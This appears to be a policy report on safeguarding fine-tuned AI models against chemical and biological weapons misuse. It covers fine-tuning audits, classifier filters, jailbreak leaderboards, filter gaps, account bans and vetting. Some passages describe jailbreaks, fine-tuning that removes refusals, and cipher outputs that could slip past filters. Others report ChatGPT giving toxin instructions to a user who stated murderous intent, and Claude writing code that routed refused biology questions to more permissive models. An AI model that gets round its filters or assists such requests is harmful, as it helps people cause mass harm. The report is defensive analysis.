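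*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) proposes a check that a host could run before deployment. The host gives the same 10 to 30 ordinary prompts to the original model and the tuned one, and records the difference in their activations. A tool called a sparse autoencoder separates that difference into simpler components, and the method discards those that reflect writing style. If the remaining difference is much larger than harmless fine-tuning would produce, the host investigates. The check doesn't require any text from the tuned model or any examples of harmful content.

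Parekh measured the results with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the main experiment, the AUROC was 1 even when harmful examples made up only 1% of the training data. With that 1% share, tests of the models' written answers found nothing.

The abstract describes this as a result across four types of model, but the main experiment used only the smallest, which had half a billion parameters. When Parekh repeated it on all four at a higher level of contamination, three reached at least 0.95. The largest had two billion parameters, far fewer than the models customers usually want to tune have.

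All the harmful examples were bad medical advice. For comparison, Parekh also trained models on a harmless legal persona and on random text, and the method flagged neither. A weapons check would have to distinguish a dangerous biology dataset from a drug company's legitimate one, which is harder because both would change how the model represents biology. The experiment doesn't show whether the method could do this.

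### Ten malicious jobs in 100,000

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when its target is very rare. If ten of a host's 100,000 fine-tuning jobs were malicious, Egler and colleagues' auditor, at its 56.2% detection rate, would catch about six and miss about four. At a 1% false positive rate, it would also flag about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless jobs.

The chance that a flagged job is malicious is

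*(0.562 × 10) / (0.562 × 10 + 0.01 × 99,990) ≈ 0.0056*

or about one in 180. The same calculation for other versions of the auditor gives the following.

| Auditor's tools and setting | Malicious jobs caught, out of 10 | Harmless jobs flagged | Flags to review per malicious job found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only, 1% false positives | 1.9 | 1,000 | 520 |
| Training data only, 1% false positives | 2.3 | 1,000 | 430 |
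| All tools, 1% false positives | 5.6 | 1,000 | 180 |
| All tools, 5% false positives | 6.0 | 5,000 | 830 |

Accepting more false alarms achieves very little. Raising the false positive rate from 1% to 5% flags about 4,000 more harmless jobs and, on average, finds less than half of one more malicious job. Parekh's method has a similar problem, because its suggested threshold allows a false positive rate of up to 2.5%, which would flag up to 2,500 harmless jobs.

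These figures also depend on the assumption that ten jobs are malicious. If only one were, a host would have to review about 1,800 flagged jobs for each malicious job it could expect to find. If 1,000 were, more than a third of the flagged jobs would be malicious.

A host therefore can't treat a flag as proof, and somebody has to review each case. If a review takes four hours, 1,000 reviews take 4,000 hours, or roughly two full-time staff for a year. A large company can afford that. It is harder to find two people who can tell a vaccine project from a weapons project, can be trusted with sensitive material, and are willing to review cases that are nearly all innocent.

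If the reviewers correctly clear 99% of the harmless jobs and recognise 90% of the malicious ones, about ten harmless customers and five malicious ones would remain. It would then be reasonable to suspend accounts or make further enquiries. This assumes that the reviewers and the auditor make different mistakes. If a misleading dataset fools both, the second check adds less than calculated here.

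Reviewers also need access to the training data and the model, which some hosts have promised to limit. Microsoft doesn't store training data when it evaluates a model, and keeps only the final verdict on whether the model can be deployed. Amazon limits access further for tuned versions of its Nova models, which it monitors for abuse while they are in use. According to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*, the checks are fully automated and nobody at the company sees what users write or what the model replies. If the system detects a possible violation, Amazon can ask the customer to explain and can suspend customers who don't cooperate.

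A hospital or law firm may choose a host because of promises like these. But a reviewer who can see only the verdict of an automated check can do little more than ask the customer about the job, and a malicious customer will have an answer ready. As a compromise, the contract could let staff look at a job only after an automated check has flagged it.

A host could also reduce the number of reviews by auditing only the jobs that involve relevant science. If these made up 2% of all jobs and included all ten malicious ones, the auditor would flag about 20 harmless jobs and six malicious ones, so more than one flag in five would be correct. The real figures would be worse, since attackers can disguise their subject and legitimate work in these sciences is more likely than other work to cause false alarms. Even so, narrowing the search first is probably the most effective improvement available.

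### The cost to honest customers

Without human review, the host would block those 1,000 harmless jobs. Customers' complaints show what such blocks can involve, but they give only the customer's side and don't show how often this happens.

In May 2026, a customer called thomas11 complained in *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?* that OpenAI had rejected a $500 training job for "harassment". The data was for a specialised programming language and, by the customer's account, contained no negative words. OpenAI's support system replied that the customer had never been charged, because the job had failed. By then, the customer had spent a week trying to rerun the job.

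Other customers describe inconsistent results. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, someone retrained a model on data that had passed before, with the same settings and random seed, and the model failed. A forum reply said OpenAI had issued an update to prevent the problem. Safety scores vary between runs, but here the test itself seems to have been at fault. The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* had checked every example with OpenAI's public moderation tool on an extremely strict setting and found nothing wrong. OpenAI still rejected the file without identifying the examples responsible.

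For the customer who posted the "refusals_v3" log, the safety test instead crashed on three separate jobs. Other customers had reported the same failure with harmless data that February. Blocking a model when its safety test doesn't finish is the cautious choice, but honest customers then lose their work whenever the test crashes.

The case most relevant to weapons comes from Azure, where Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, needed violent examples to train a classifier. Microsoft had already approved her organisation to modify its content filters, but the data screen found 70 violations and stopped the job. A strict weapons screen would also block vaccine researchers, emergency planners and people building tools to detect weapons requests. Their training data resembles an attacker's more closely than a shop's does, so most false alarms would affect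 people whose work reduces the danger.

### What a credible weapons evaluation would need

A convincing weapons test would start with the base model. Removing refusals doesn't add knowledge, so a host could remove them itself, in a secure setting, and have experts measure what the resulting copy can do. If that copy gives no meaningful help with weapons, a customer's copy trained on a few hundred support tickets won't either, even if it never refuses. The host would need to test each base model only once, and could focus its scrutiny on customers whose data might add scientific skill.

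For those customers, the host would put the same questions to the tuned model, the released base model and the copy of the base model without refusals. That copy lets the host distinguish skill added by fine-tuning from the effect of removing refusals.

Expert graders are necessary because a fluent answer can be wrong in ways that only a specialist would notice. Automated judges are an inexpensive way to count refusals, but one that checks only for compliance would count a confident wrong answer about a pathogen as dangerous. The experts also shouldn't know which model produced which answer, or they may look for danger in the one they already suspect.

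The test questions have to stay secret, partly because good ones may be sensitive. If they leak, a customer can train a model to refuse them. They may also end up in the training data of later models, which would then seem more capable than they are. A host would need to replace questions regularly and ask each one many times and in different wordings.

Thinking Machines Lab did much of this for its own models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, before releasing their weights in 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the company's internal tests of what the models knew about the four kinds of weapon and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. Four outside organisations also tested the models, including FAR.AI, which looked at weapons and cybersecurity. Thinking Machines also fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests, and found these provided no new uplift and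 remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

That comparison suits a decision about releasing weights, which depends on what the release adds to the models already available. A host deciding whether to accept a customer's fine-tuning job needs to compare the resulting model with the base model. Otherwise capability could rise gradually from one customer's model to the next, as it can across open-weight releases.

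The company argues that hosted fine-tuning is less risky than releasing weights because the provider can monitor use, maintain safeguards and revoke access. This is true while the model stays on the service, but Tinker customers can download their trained weights. If a customer plans to take the weights elsewhere, the company's last chance to test the model is before the download.

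## Can output filters make up for a model that no longer refuses?

A host that keeps a customised model on its own servers can block dangerous answers with an output classifier, or filter, even if the model no longer refuses. The filter is separate from the model's weights, so a customer's fine-tuning can't change it.

Anthropic already sells one model in two forms on this principle. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two have identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, which has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted organisations can use Mythos with some of those safeguards relaxed.

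With a filter in place, a harmful answer has to get through two stages:

*P(harmful answer reaches the user) = P(model gives it) × P(filter misses it, given that the model gives it)*

Fine-tuning can push the first probability close to 1, and everything then depends on the second.

### One request from start to finish

A hypothetical host forbids any help with baking sourdough bread. A customer has fine-tuned a model on its own kitchen notes, and the model no longer refuses to answer questions about sourdough. A user asks why a jar of flour and water has stopped bubbling.

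The host first runs an input check. Its classifier scores the request from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to concern the forbidden subject, and the host blocks anything above 0.8. This request scores 0.4, because people mix flour and water for many reasons, so the host passes it to the model.

As the tuned model answers, the classifier scores each new batch of words together with the question. The opening lines, about room temperature, score 0.5. Then the answer turns to feeding a starter and mixing it into dough, the score passes 0.8, and the host stops the answer. The user keeps the part that has already appeared and gets either an error message or a reply from a different model.

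A threshold of 0.4 would have stopped this conversation sooner but also blocked people asking about pancake batter, a trade-off that every filter involves.

Real filters work in much the same way. On Azure, Microsoft checks both the request and the answer, and when it blocks something, the customer gets an error naming the category of harm. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, its checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

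### Filters built for weapons subjects

The best public evidence comes from Anthropic, which in 2025 introduced classifiers trained on artificial examples. It generated the examples from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. For instance, help with chemistry homework is allowed, but help with making chemical weapons is not. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 86% of advanced jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model out of its safeguards) succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them.

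Those two figures imply that the classifiers missed about 5% of the attempts that got past the model itself (4.4 / 86). At that rate, roughly 5% of attempts would succeed against a model that never refused, compared with 4.4% against the ordinary model, so refusals added very little against skilled attackers. The real figure could be higher, because attackers who don't have to get around refusals can concentrate entirely on the filter.

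The first version raised computing costs by 23.7%. It also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. That average understates the effect on specialists. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the accompanying paper, found that the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions on a general chemistry test but 26% on a much harder one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes.

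*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successors. The Anthropic team first replaced separate checks on questions and answers with one classifier that reads both together, because an answer can look harmless without the question. To save money, they then put a cheaper classifier in front and passed only suspicious exchanges to the better one. Finally, they replaced the cheaper classifier with a probe on the guarded model's activations.

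Paid testers tried to get each version to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A bypass counted as serious if it got more than five of the questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Serious bypasses found | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first version = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on questions and answers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
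| One classifier reading both | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving comes from how rarely the expensive check has to run:

*cost = cost of first check + share passed on × cost of second check*

In the third version, the first check used about a third as much computing as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the computing needed to run the second check on everything. A probe needs almost no extra computing, because it reuses numbers the model has already computed. This one passed on 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to about 0.055, an eightfold saving. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at roughly 1% of what it takes to run Claude Opus 4. That is too little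 to be a good reason for a large host to go without a filter, though a small host would still have to build one.

The evidence that the newest version is harder to beat is weaker than the table suggests. If it were no better than the first, attackers would have been expected to find about 3.7 serious bypasses in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The tests also used different models, and some used different questions and rewards. Despite more than 1,700 hours of trying, no one found a way to get all eight questions answered in that much detail. Nobody in the paid programme had found one against the third version either, but experts outside it later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

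How much the refusal rate fell also depends on the comparison. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. The drop is about a third when compared with the version of the older system that Cunningham and colleagues ran themselves, and the two intermediate versions refused less than the final one. All of these rates are low enough that most users would never notice the filter.

### Filtering a fine-tuned model

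Cunningham and colleagues tested standard Claude models, not copies that customers had fine-tuned. Fine-tuning a model can change the text that the classifier has to judge, though not the classifier itself. A fine-tuned model might answer in a company's private abbreviations or in a cipher it was taught, and a classifier trained on ordinary language could miss the meaning.

A probe may detect a subject that the wording hides, but one trained on the original model may become less accurate after fine-tuning, which changes the weights that produce the activations it reads. This would matter a good deal in the newest Anthropic system, where the probe decides which exchanges the separate classifier checks and contributes 55% of the final score for those it passes on. The design that needs the least compute therefore gets only part of the advantage of keeping the filter outside the weights.

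In the earlier test against cipher training, probes worked well on fine-tuned models, which is somewhat reassuring, though the test covered only a few models. A host could check each tuned model by running a fixed set of harmful and harmless conversations through it and comparing the probe's scores with those from the original model. If the scores had shifted, the host could retrain the probe or, at greater expense, send all of that customer's traffic to the separate classifier.

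Using a probe and a separate classifier together is better than relying on either alone. Cunningham and colleagues found that their mistakes were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and that combining them stopped more attacks. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests, so a host that gave it more weight would probably annoy more scientists.

### Four companies, the same attacks

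FAR.AI, the non-profit that helped defeat the safeguards of 21 open-weight models, also tested the flagship closed models of four companies in July 2026 (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). It used 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 chosen by an experienced tester, across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least three quarters of the 72 harmful requests in one of these domains.

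| Model | Universal attacks among 1,000 random ones | Universal attacks among 500 expert ones | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The costs assume that an attacker searches at random and already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would really cost. If 1,000 random attacks include no universal ones, the true share of universal attacks is probably below 0.3%, by the 3/*n* rule. Many could still exist, because the pieces combine in over 100 million ways. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, and these can be more powerful.

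Protection varied between domains as well as companies. Grok was cheapest to break in cybersecurity, at $24. Ten of the expert attacks were universal in biology against the previous version, Grok 4.3, but none were against Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, describes the $58 attack as drawing out harmful information in every domain. The full results don't support this, because the $58 figure is for an attack that is universal in at least one domain.

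The biology result may also make Grok look safer than it is. FAR.AI used another language model to grade the replies, and compared with human graders it missed a third of the successful attacks in biology. An attack that worked on every biology request would therefore score about 67% on average, too low to count as universal. The misses can't have been spread evenly, because the ten attacks on Grok 4.3 would then have been unlikely to qualify. Still, finding no universal attacks in biology doesn't mean that Grok 4.5 reliably withheld help. The grader's misses matter less for Claude and GPT, because people who checked 100 replies from an earlier version of each found no successful attacks.

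FAR.AI has turned the exercise into a Minimal Standard, which requires developers to have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards that stop any known or easily discovered attack of these kinds from reliably getting usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Other companies already run every defence the standard requires, so a developer that fails is vulnerable to attacks that its competitors know how to stop. FAR.AI says that passing doesn't certify a model as secure.

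These tests covered standard models with all their safeguards on, including refusal training, so they don't show how well the filters would work alone. The tests measured whether replies were detailed and relevant, but not whether they were correct. In Anthropic's tests, two ways of getting past the safeguards cut a model's score on hard science questions from 74% to 49% with one method and 32% with the other, but Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this drop disappears as models improve.

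The method doesn't require a standard model, though. A host could run the same attacks on a customer's fine-tuned copy with its filters on, and a large buyer could ask for the results before signing a contract.

Independent evidence on biology filters is otherwise thin. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that outsiders spent over 1,000 hours attacking Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, and that the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Both results appear under cybersecurity. For Mythos 5.1, *Review of the CB risk determination* criticises Anthropic for disclosing no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk. Anthropic has given some outsiders good access, however. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes letting government testers see the classifiers' scores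 during testing, which made weaknesses easier to find.

### When the customer controls the filter

Many hosts sell filtering as an adjustable feature. For Azure's OpenAI models, Microsoft's documentation says "All safety policies are configurable." By default, Azure filters at medium severity for the same four categories as Microsoft's training-data screen, and it also checks for attempts to trick the model. At least one customer needed Microsoft's approval before she could modify her filters, so customers may not be entirely free to loosen them.

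Some customers have good reasons to change a host's filters. A crime novelist needs a model that can write about violence, and a suicide helpline needs one that can discuss suicide. These reasons apply to the filters for violence and self-harm, but few customers could give a similar reason for switching off a filter that covers nerve agents. A host could therefore let customers configure the ordinary filters while keeping control of the weapons filter. Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when it exempted some users from its weapons classifiers only after manually reviewing their organisations and information security.

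Here too, Microsoft lists no separate category for mass-casualty weapons, so there may be little for a customer to switch off. The violence category covers instructions for violent acts that could cause mass harm. It should catch a request that openly mentions killing people but is much less likely to catch a question about why a cell culture keeps dying.

Developers can fill this gap by supplying their filter with the model. Anthropic runs its biology classifiers on Fable when customers use it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, although the August 2026 update was due to reach those services later than Anthropic's own. OpenAI also checks for biology on its own service. As Cunningham and colleagues describe it, a fast classifier identifies conversations about the subject, and another that uses more computing power examines them. A company that hosts an open-weight model gets no such filter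 with the weights, so it has to build or buy one.

An ordinary chat model may not work well as the filter. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested five general-purpose models as biosecurity screeners, using stand-ins for toxins and for harmless material. Excluding cases where a model refused to judge or returned an error, the models caught between 1% and 78% of the toxin stand-ins. The model that caught 78% also flagged 18% of the harmless ones.

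Claude Opus 4.8 caught 38% of the toxin stand-ins it judged, with no false alarms, but it judged only 29 of them, compared with 82 harmless items. If it received 100 of each, as the complete results for two other models suggest, it failed to judge 71 toxin stand-ins and 18 harmless items. A host that treated those failures as warnings would have caught 82% of the toxin stand-ins, with an 18% false positive rate. That might be good enough to choose cases for human review, but it would be a poor basis for blocking customers automatically.

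### Legitimate biology

A weapons filter that works will also block biologists doing legitimate work. Growing a pathogen can be a step towards a live vaccine, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from components of snake venom. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, so it launched the model in June 2026 with almost all biology blocked. Across all subjects, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

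In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it, which cut biology blocks by about 85% in its tests. Most questions about symptoms or laboratory results now get through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design often don't. Anthropic still advises professional biologists and drug developers not to rely on Fable.

Average refusal rates can hide this problem. Suppose 0.2% of a host's traffic is advanced chemistry and its filter wrongly blocks 26% of that, as the 2025 classifiers did on the harder test. Those errors would make up 0.052% of all traffic, about the same as the newest system's total refusal rate. The published rate would look excellent even though chemists found the service hard to use. A host with scientific customers should measure false positives on scientific requests like theirs.

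Anthropic softens the effect by passing blocked biology requests to Claude Opus 5, which has less biological ability. This could work for customised models too, because a standard model would still refuse dangerous requests. But the standard model would lack the customer's training, so a laboratory that had tuned a model to its own procedures would get a generic answer. Customers who use Claude through its API must also set up the rerouting themselves.

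Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* offers advanced biology capabilities to life scientists who pass a verification process. A host that did the same could keep a strict filter for everyone else, but its safety would then depend partly on how well it verifies people.

### Traffic that bypasses the filter

A filter can also fail because it isn't switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's biology classifiers didn't run on the services where contractors rate its models' answers. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 50,000 people. A setting meant for internal use had disabled both the blocking and the logs that would have revealed the problem.

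Anthropic later had a model search every message those people had sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, nearly all of them from Anthropic's teams or from safety testing. Staff read the 62 that remained and a sample of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but concedes that finding it makes it more likely that other undiscovered gaps exist.

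The mistake would be easy to repeat on a platform with thousands of customised models, each with its own settings. Microsoft's documentation explains how customers can send a test prompt to confirm that Azure's filters are active. A host could catch the mistake at little expense by automatically sending such a prompt every day through every route users have to a model, and raising an alarm whenever the answer isn't blocked.

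Later checks can catch some of what the live filter misses. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' clouds, partly to find attacks spread across many requests. If a live filter misses 5% of dangerous exchanges and a later review misses 20% of those, 1% escape both. The later review can't take back an answer, but it can alert the host to a persistent user, and the host may then suspend the account. As with the auditor and its human reviewers, the second check adds less if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

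Timm and colleagues therefore recommend checking requests, answers, the model's written reasoning and its activations, and training models to put their developer's instructions above a user's. Fine-tuning can directly undo only that training, although a probe that checks activations may need adjusting afterwards. However, a customer who downloads the weights and runs the model elsewhere avoids all of the checks.

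## What do identity checks and account bans achieve?

A filter stops one answer at a time, and the person who asked can try again. Hosts therefore also warn, suspend or ban customers who keep asking, and they check who a customer is before giving access to the riskiest abilities. OpenAI has published its steps for doing this, and Anthropic has described several cases in detail. Neither company was writing about fine-tuned models in particular, but a host could take the same steps with any model that stays on its servers.

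### From a warning to a ban

OpenAI added these checks with GPT-5 and currently applies them to risky or suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. A classifier sorts requests by risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If such requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model.

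That organisation is often a business with users of its own. A tutoring company might serve 5,000 chemistry students through one OpenAI account, and two of them might keep asking about nerve agents. OpenAI sees all the requests as coming from the company. If the company doesn't stop the two students in time, the other 4,998 lose their tutor too.

To avoid this, the company can attach a safety identifier to each request. This is a stable code for each user, such as a scrambled version of an email address, that lets OpenAI act against one person. OpenAI may first hold back that user's answers while it runs more checks. If it is highly confident that the user has broken the rules, it blocks the identifier completely, and it currently has no way to unblock one, even if the block was a mistake.

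OpenAI recommends user identifiers but doesn't require them, and it relies on the customer to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. An honest company has good reason to cooperate because it could lose its own access, but a dishonest one could give every user a new identifier each day, and OpenAI would have no obvious way of knowing. The scheme therefore mostly protects honest companies from their own users, and gives OpenAI much less control over a customer that sells access to people who want to hide.

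OpenAI describes this process for its standard models and refers customers to a separate page about customised ones, so it isn't clear that a fine-tuned copy of an older model gets the same monitoring.

### Five cases at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish such evidence about its own platform. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm.

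| Research | Route to Claude | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing a mosquito-borne virus | A platform serving dozens of life scientists, which hid their location | A classifier blocked the request and Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | US servers and an anonymous email address | Classifiers on stronger models confined the work to two weak ones |
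| How poxviruses evade the immune system | A reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers | Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
| Cataloguing and optimising venom components | An account in an unsupported region | The classifier let most of the work through; Anthropic later banned the account |
| Redesigning toxins by computer | An account in an unsupported region | The classifier let most of the work through; Anthropic later banned the account |

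The mosquito-borne virus case is the most informative about bans. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. Anthropic investigated because the applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. It traced the request to a platform for scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform sent its traffic through US servers and used a zero-data-retention service, which keeps no record of conversations. Its developer had also arranged for a competitor's model to receive questions that Claude would refuse.

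Anthropic banned the linked accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and shared its findings with the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the platform's users were still reaching Claude through partners that kept no data. Claude wrote much of the code that sent biology questions to more permissive models, because the developer had described the task as a fix for excessive refusals.

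The ban therefore caused very little delay. The classifier worked better, since it blocked every exchange connected with the original request. But the research continued, and Claude later helped edit papers that described the changes to the virus as a loss of function rather than a gain.

People blocked by a safeguard can switch to a weaker model or a less careful company, and Anthropic saw both. The bird flu researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and then Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, because its stronger ones blocked the subject. Anthropic judges that the help the researcher got over several weeks and thousands of messages was mostly clerical, which is a good result for the safeguard. The platform's users could instead get answers from another company, and Anthropic could not control how much those answers helped.

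In the venom and toxin cases, the classifier worked as Anthropic intended. Anthropic designed it to keep novices away from known weapons, and it can't determine whether a new compound will become a painkiller or a poison. Anthropic banned both accounts for using Claude from unsupported regions, rather than under the weapons clause as one might have expected, because it was easier to establish where the users were than what they intended.

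Geography, though, is a very imprecise test for weapons work. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with the institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 distinct research efforts. A regional ban excludes all of them, although most were ordinary civilian science and only some had notable potential for both harmful and beneficial use.

Intent was uncertain throughout. In the toxin case, the researcher told Claude to keep descriptions of the agents vague in progress reports, which looks suspicious but could also reflect secrecy about unpublished work. Scientists may also not know what their own research is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of people, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called it "an incredibly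 nuanced situation", according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*.

That headline goes further than Anthropic does. The company presents the cases as evidence that state-linked scientists routinely evade its controls to do research that could be misused, but not as evidence of an imminent threat. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, was more alarmed and called them "chilling examples", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The two reactions are compatible, because research can be alarming even when Claude contributed little to it.

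### Misuse that nobody noticed

*Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation into events in the summer of 2025. The investigation found that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons, which can kill without being mass-casualty weapons. Biology and terrorism experts later reviewed the conversations and judged some of the answers accurate, according to people familiar with the matter. The Journal described the instructions as pitched at the level of a high-school student.

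OpenAI banned these users but, according to the Journal, didn't notify the authorities. The company says it tells law enforcement when it considers a danger credible. A ban ends someone's access to ChatGPT but doesn't stop them from carrying out a plan to poison somebody, so whether OpenAI calls the police may matter more than the ban.

Anthropic's scientists gave few clues about their intentions, but at least one ChatGPT user was explicit. *“부모 살해할 거야” 독극물 제조법 묻자 술술… AI의 섬뜩한 친절* (김, 2026), a South Korean newspaper report, describes a user who asked early in 2026 how to make a banned toxin and said it was for killing their parents. ChatGPT gave detailed instructions. The safeguards failed even though the request required no difficult judgement about dual-use science.

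These cases also show how much the timing of a ban matters. A host can withhold only the help that a user hasn't yet received. Someone who wants to make a poison may need one good answer, and a ban the next day comes too late. A research project that takes thousands of messages is easier to interrupt. Even then, the user keeps whatever they have already made. Anthropic banned a group in Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for missiles, but the group had by then built a simulation toolkit that works offline. (These were conventional weapons.)

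Neither company's cases reveal how much misuse went unnoticed. The number a host reports depends on two unknowns:

*cases found = cases that exist × share the host detects*

Nobody can work out a rate of misuse from the number of detected cases without knowing how many were missed. Five detected cases could be five out of six or five out of 500, and a rising count could mean more misuse or better detection. The same problem applies to the "hundreds" at OpenAI, who are only the people the company or others noticed.

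How a host searches also affects what it finds. Anthropic's 30-day search started from state institutions, so it was unlikely to turn up a lone person in Ohio using a home internet connection. In all five case studies, the users had also broken regional rules, which gave investigators something to find besides the biology. A user in a permitted country leaves fewer such traces, and one who reaches the model through a zero-data-retention service may leave hardly any.

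A host could estimate what it misses by asking trusted testers to pose as malicious customers. If it caught 12 out of 40, it would be detecting roughly 30% of misuse of that kind. It could also compare two independent methods of detection. Suppose classifier alerts identify 20 accounts and a review of suspicious payments identifies 15, with ten on both lists. The estimated total is

*20 × 15 / 10 = 30*

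The two lists contain 25 different accounts, so about five others have escaped both methods. The true number would be higher if the methods tend to miss the same people, such as a careful attacker who both words requests innocently and pays with an unflagged card, but the estimate would still be more informative than a count of bans.

### Vetting before access

Bans come after at least some of the misuse, so hosts have also tried choosing their customers in advance. Thinking Machines Lab opened its Tinker service in October 2025 as a private beta for a small, selected group. *Mira Murati's AI Lab Releases Its First Product* (Crouse, 2025) lists early users at Princeton, Stanford, Berkeley and the non-profit Redwood Research. BGR's *Tinker Is Thinking Machines Lab's First AI Product* reports that the company kept a waitlist and approved users over time, and suggests that this vetting could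 help prevent abuse.

New services also commonly use waitlists to limit demand, so safety may not have been the main purpose of Tinker's. The waitlist ended about ten weeks after launch, when Tinker became generally available on 12 December with an expanded list of models that included Kimi K2 (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

Vetting can give reviewers context for judging flagged data. The Stanford group, one of the early users, trained a model to reason about chemistry, and an automated check might well have flagged its data. A reviewer who knew the customer was a university chemistry project could have cleared the data much faster than one who had only the file.

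OpenAI asks for more from biologists. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an applicant to have a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The terms also cover internal controls, including channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person who watches for insider threats. The institution must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. It must also pay what OpenAI owes to third parties if someone breaks the terms when using the access, unless it is a government body that can't legally agree to this.

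These conditions give a contract much more force than it has over an anonymous user. A university has a lot to lose, including money and its reputation, and it employs compliance staff. But OpenAI relies heavily on what applicants tell it. They confirm many of their internal controls by ticking boxes, and although a false answer is a serious breach of contract, someone has to discover it.

OpenAI also limits what approved users can do. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions more detailed answers on subjects with both good and harmful uses, but the company still blocks help with weapons and monitors for abuse. It offers its most capable life-science model, GPT-Rosalind, only to eligible institutions, according to OpenAI's *Request access*.

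Anthropic kept its two-version approach in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos, the version with looser safeguards. The company's verification programme for life scientists also loosens the biology safeguards on the cheaper Opus and Sonnet models.

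The looser safeguards may be more useful to a biologist than the stronger model. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on one protein design test, while Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. Approving the wrong customer could therefore be a serious mistake even if that customer gets only Opus 5.5, the cheaper model.

Anthropic's 30-day record-keeping applies to Mythos customers by default, so vetting doesn't replace monitoring. For organisations that won't allow this, the company is developing automated checks that run on records in the customer's own storage. These could make it harder to hide misuse through zero data retention, provided the customer can't tamper with the records.

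An identity check establishes who somebody is, but the host still has to infer what they intend to do. Checks should work well against a lone novice, who would struggle to pass without a laboratory or affiliation. They work much less well against a state weapons programme, which can supply real scientists with real jobs. Anthropic's bird flu researcher worked in a credible institutional setting, and better proof of identity wouldn't have shown what the research was for.

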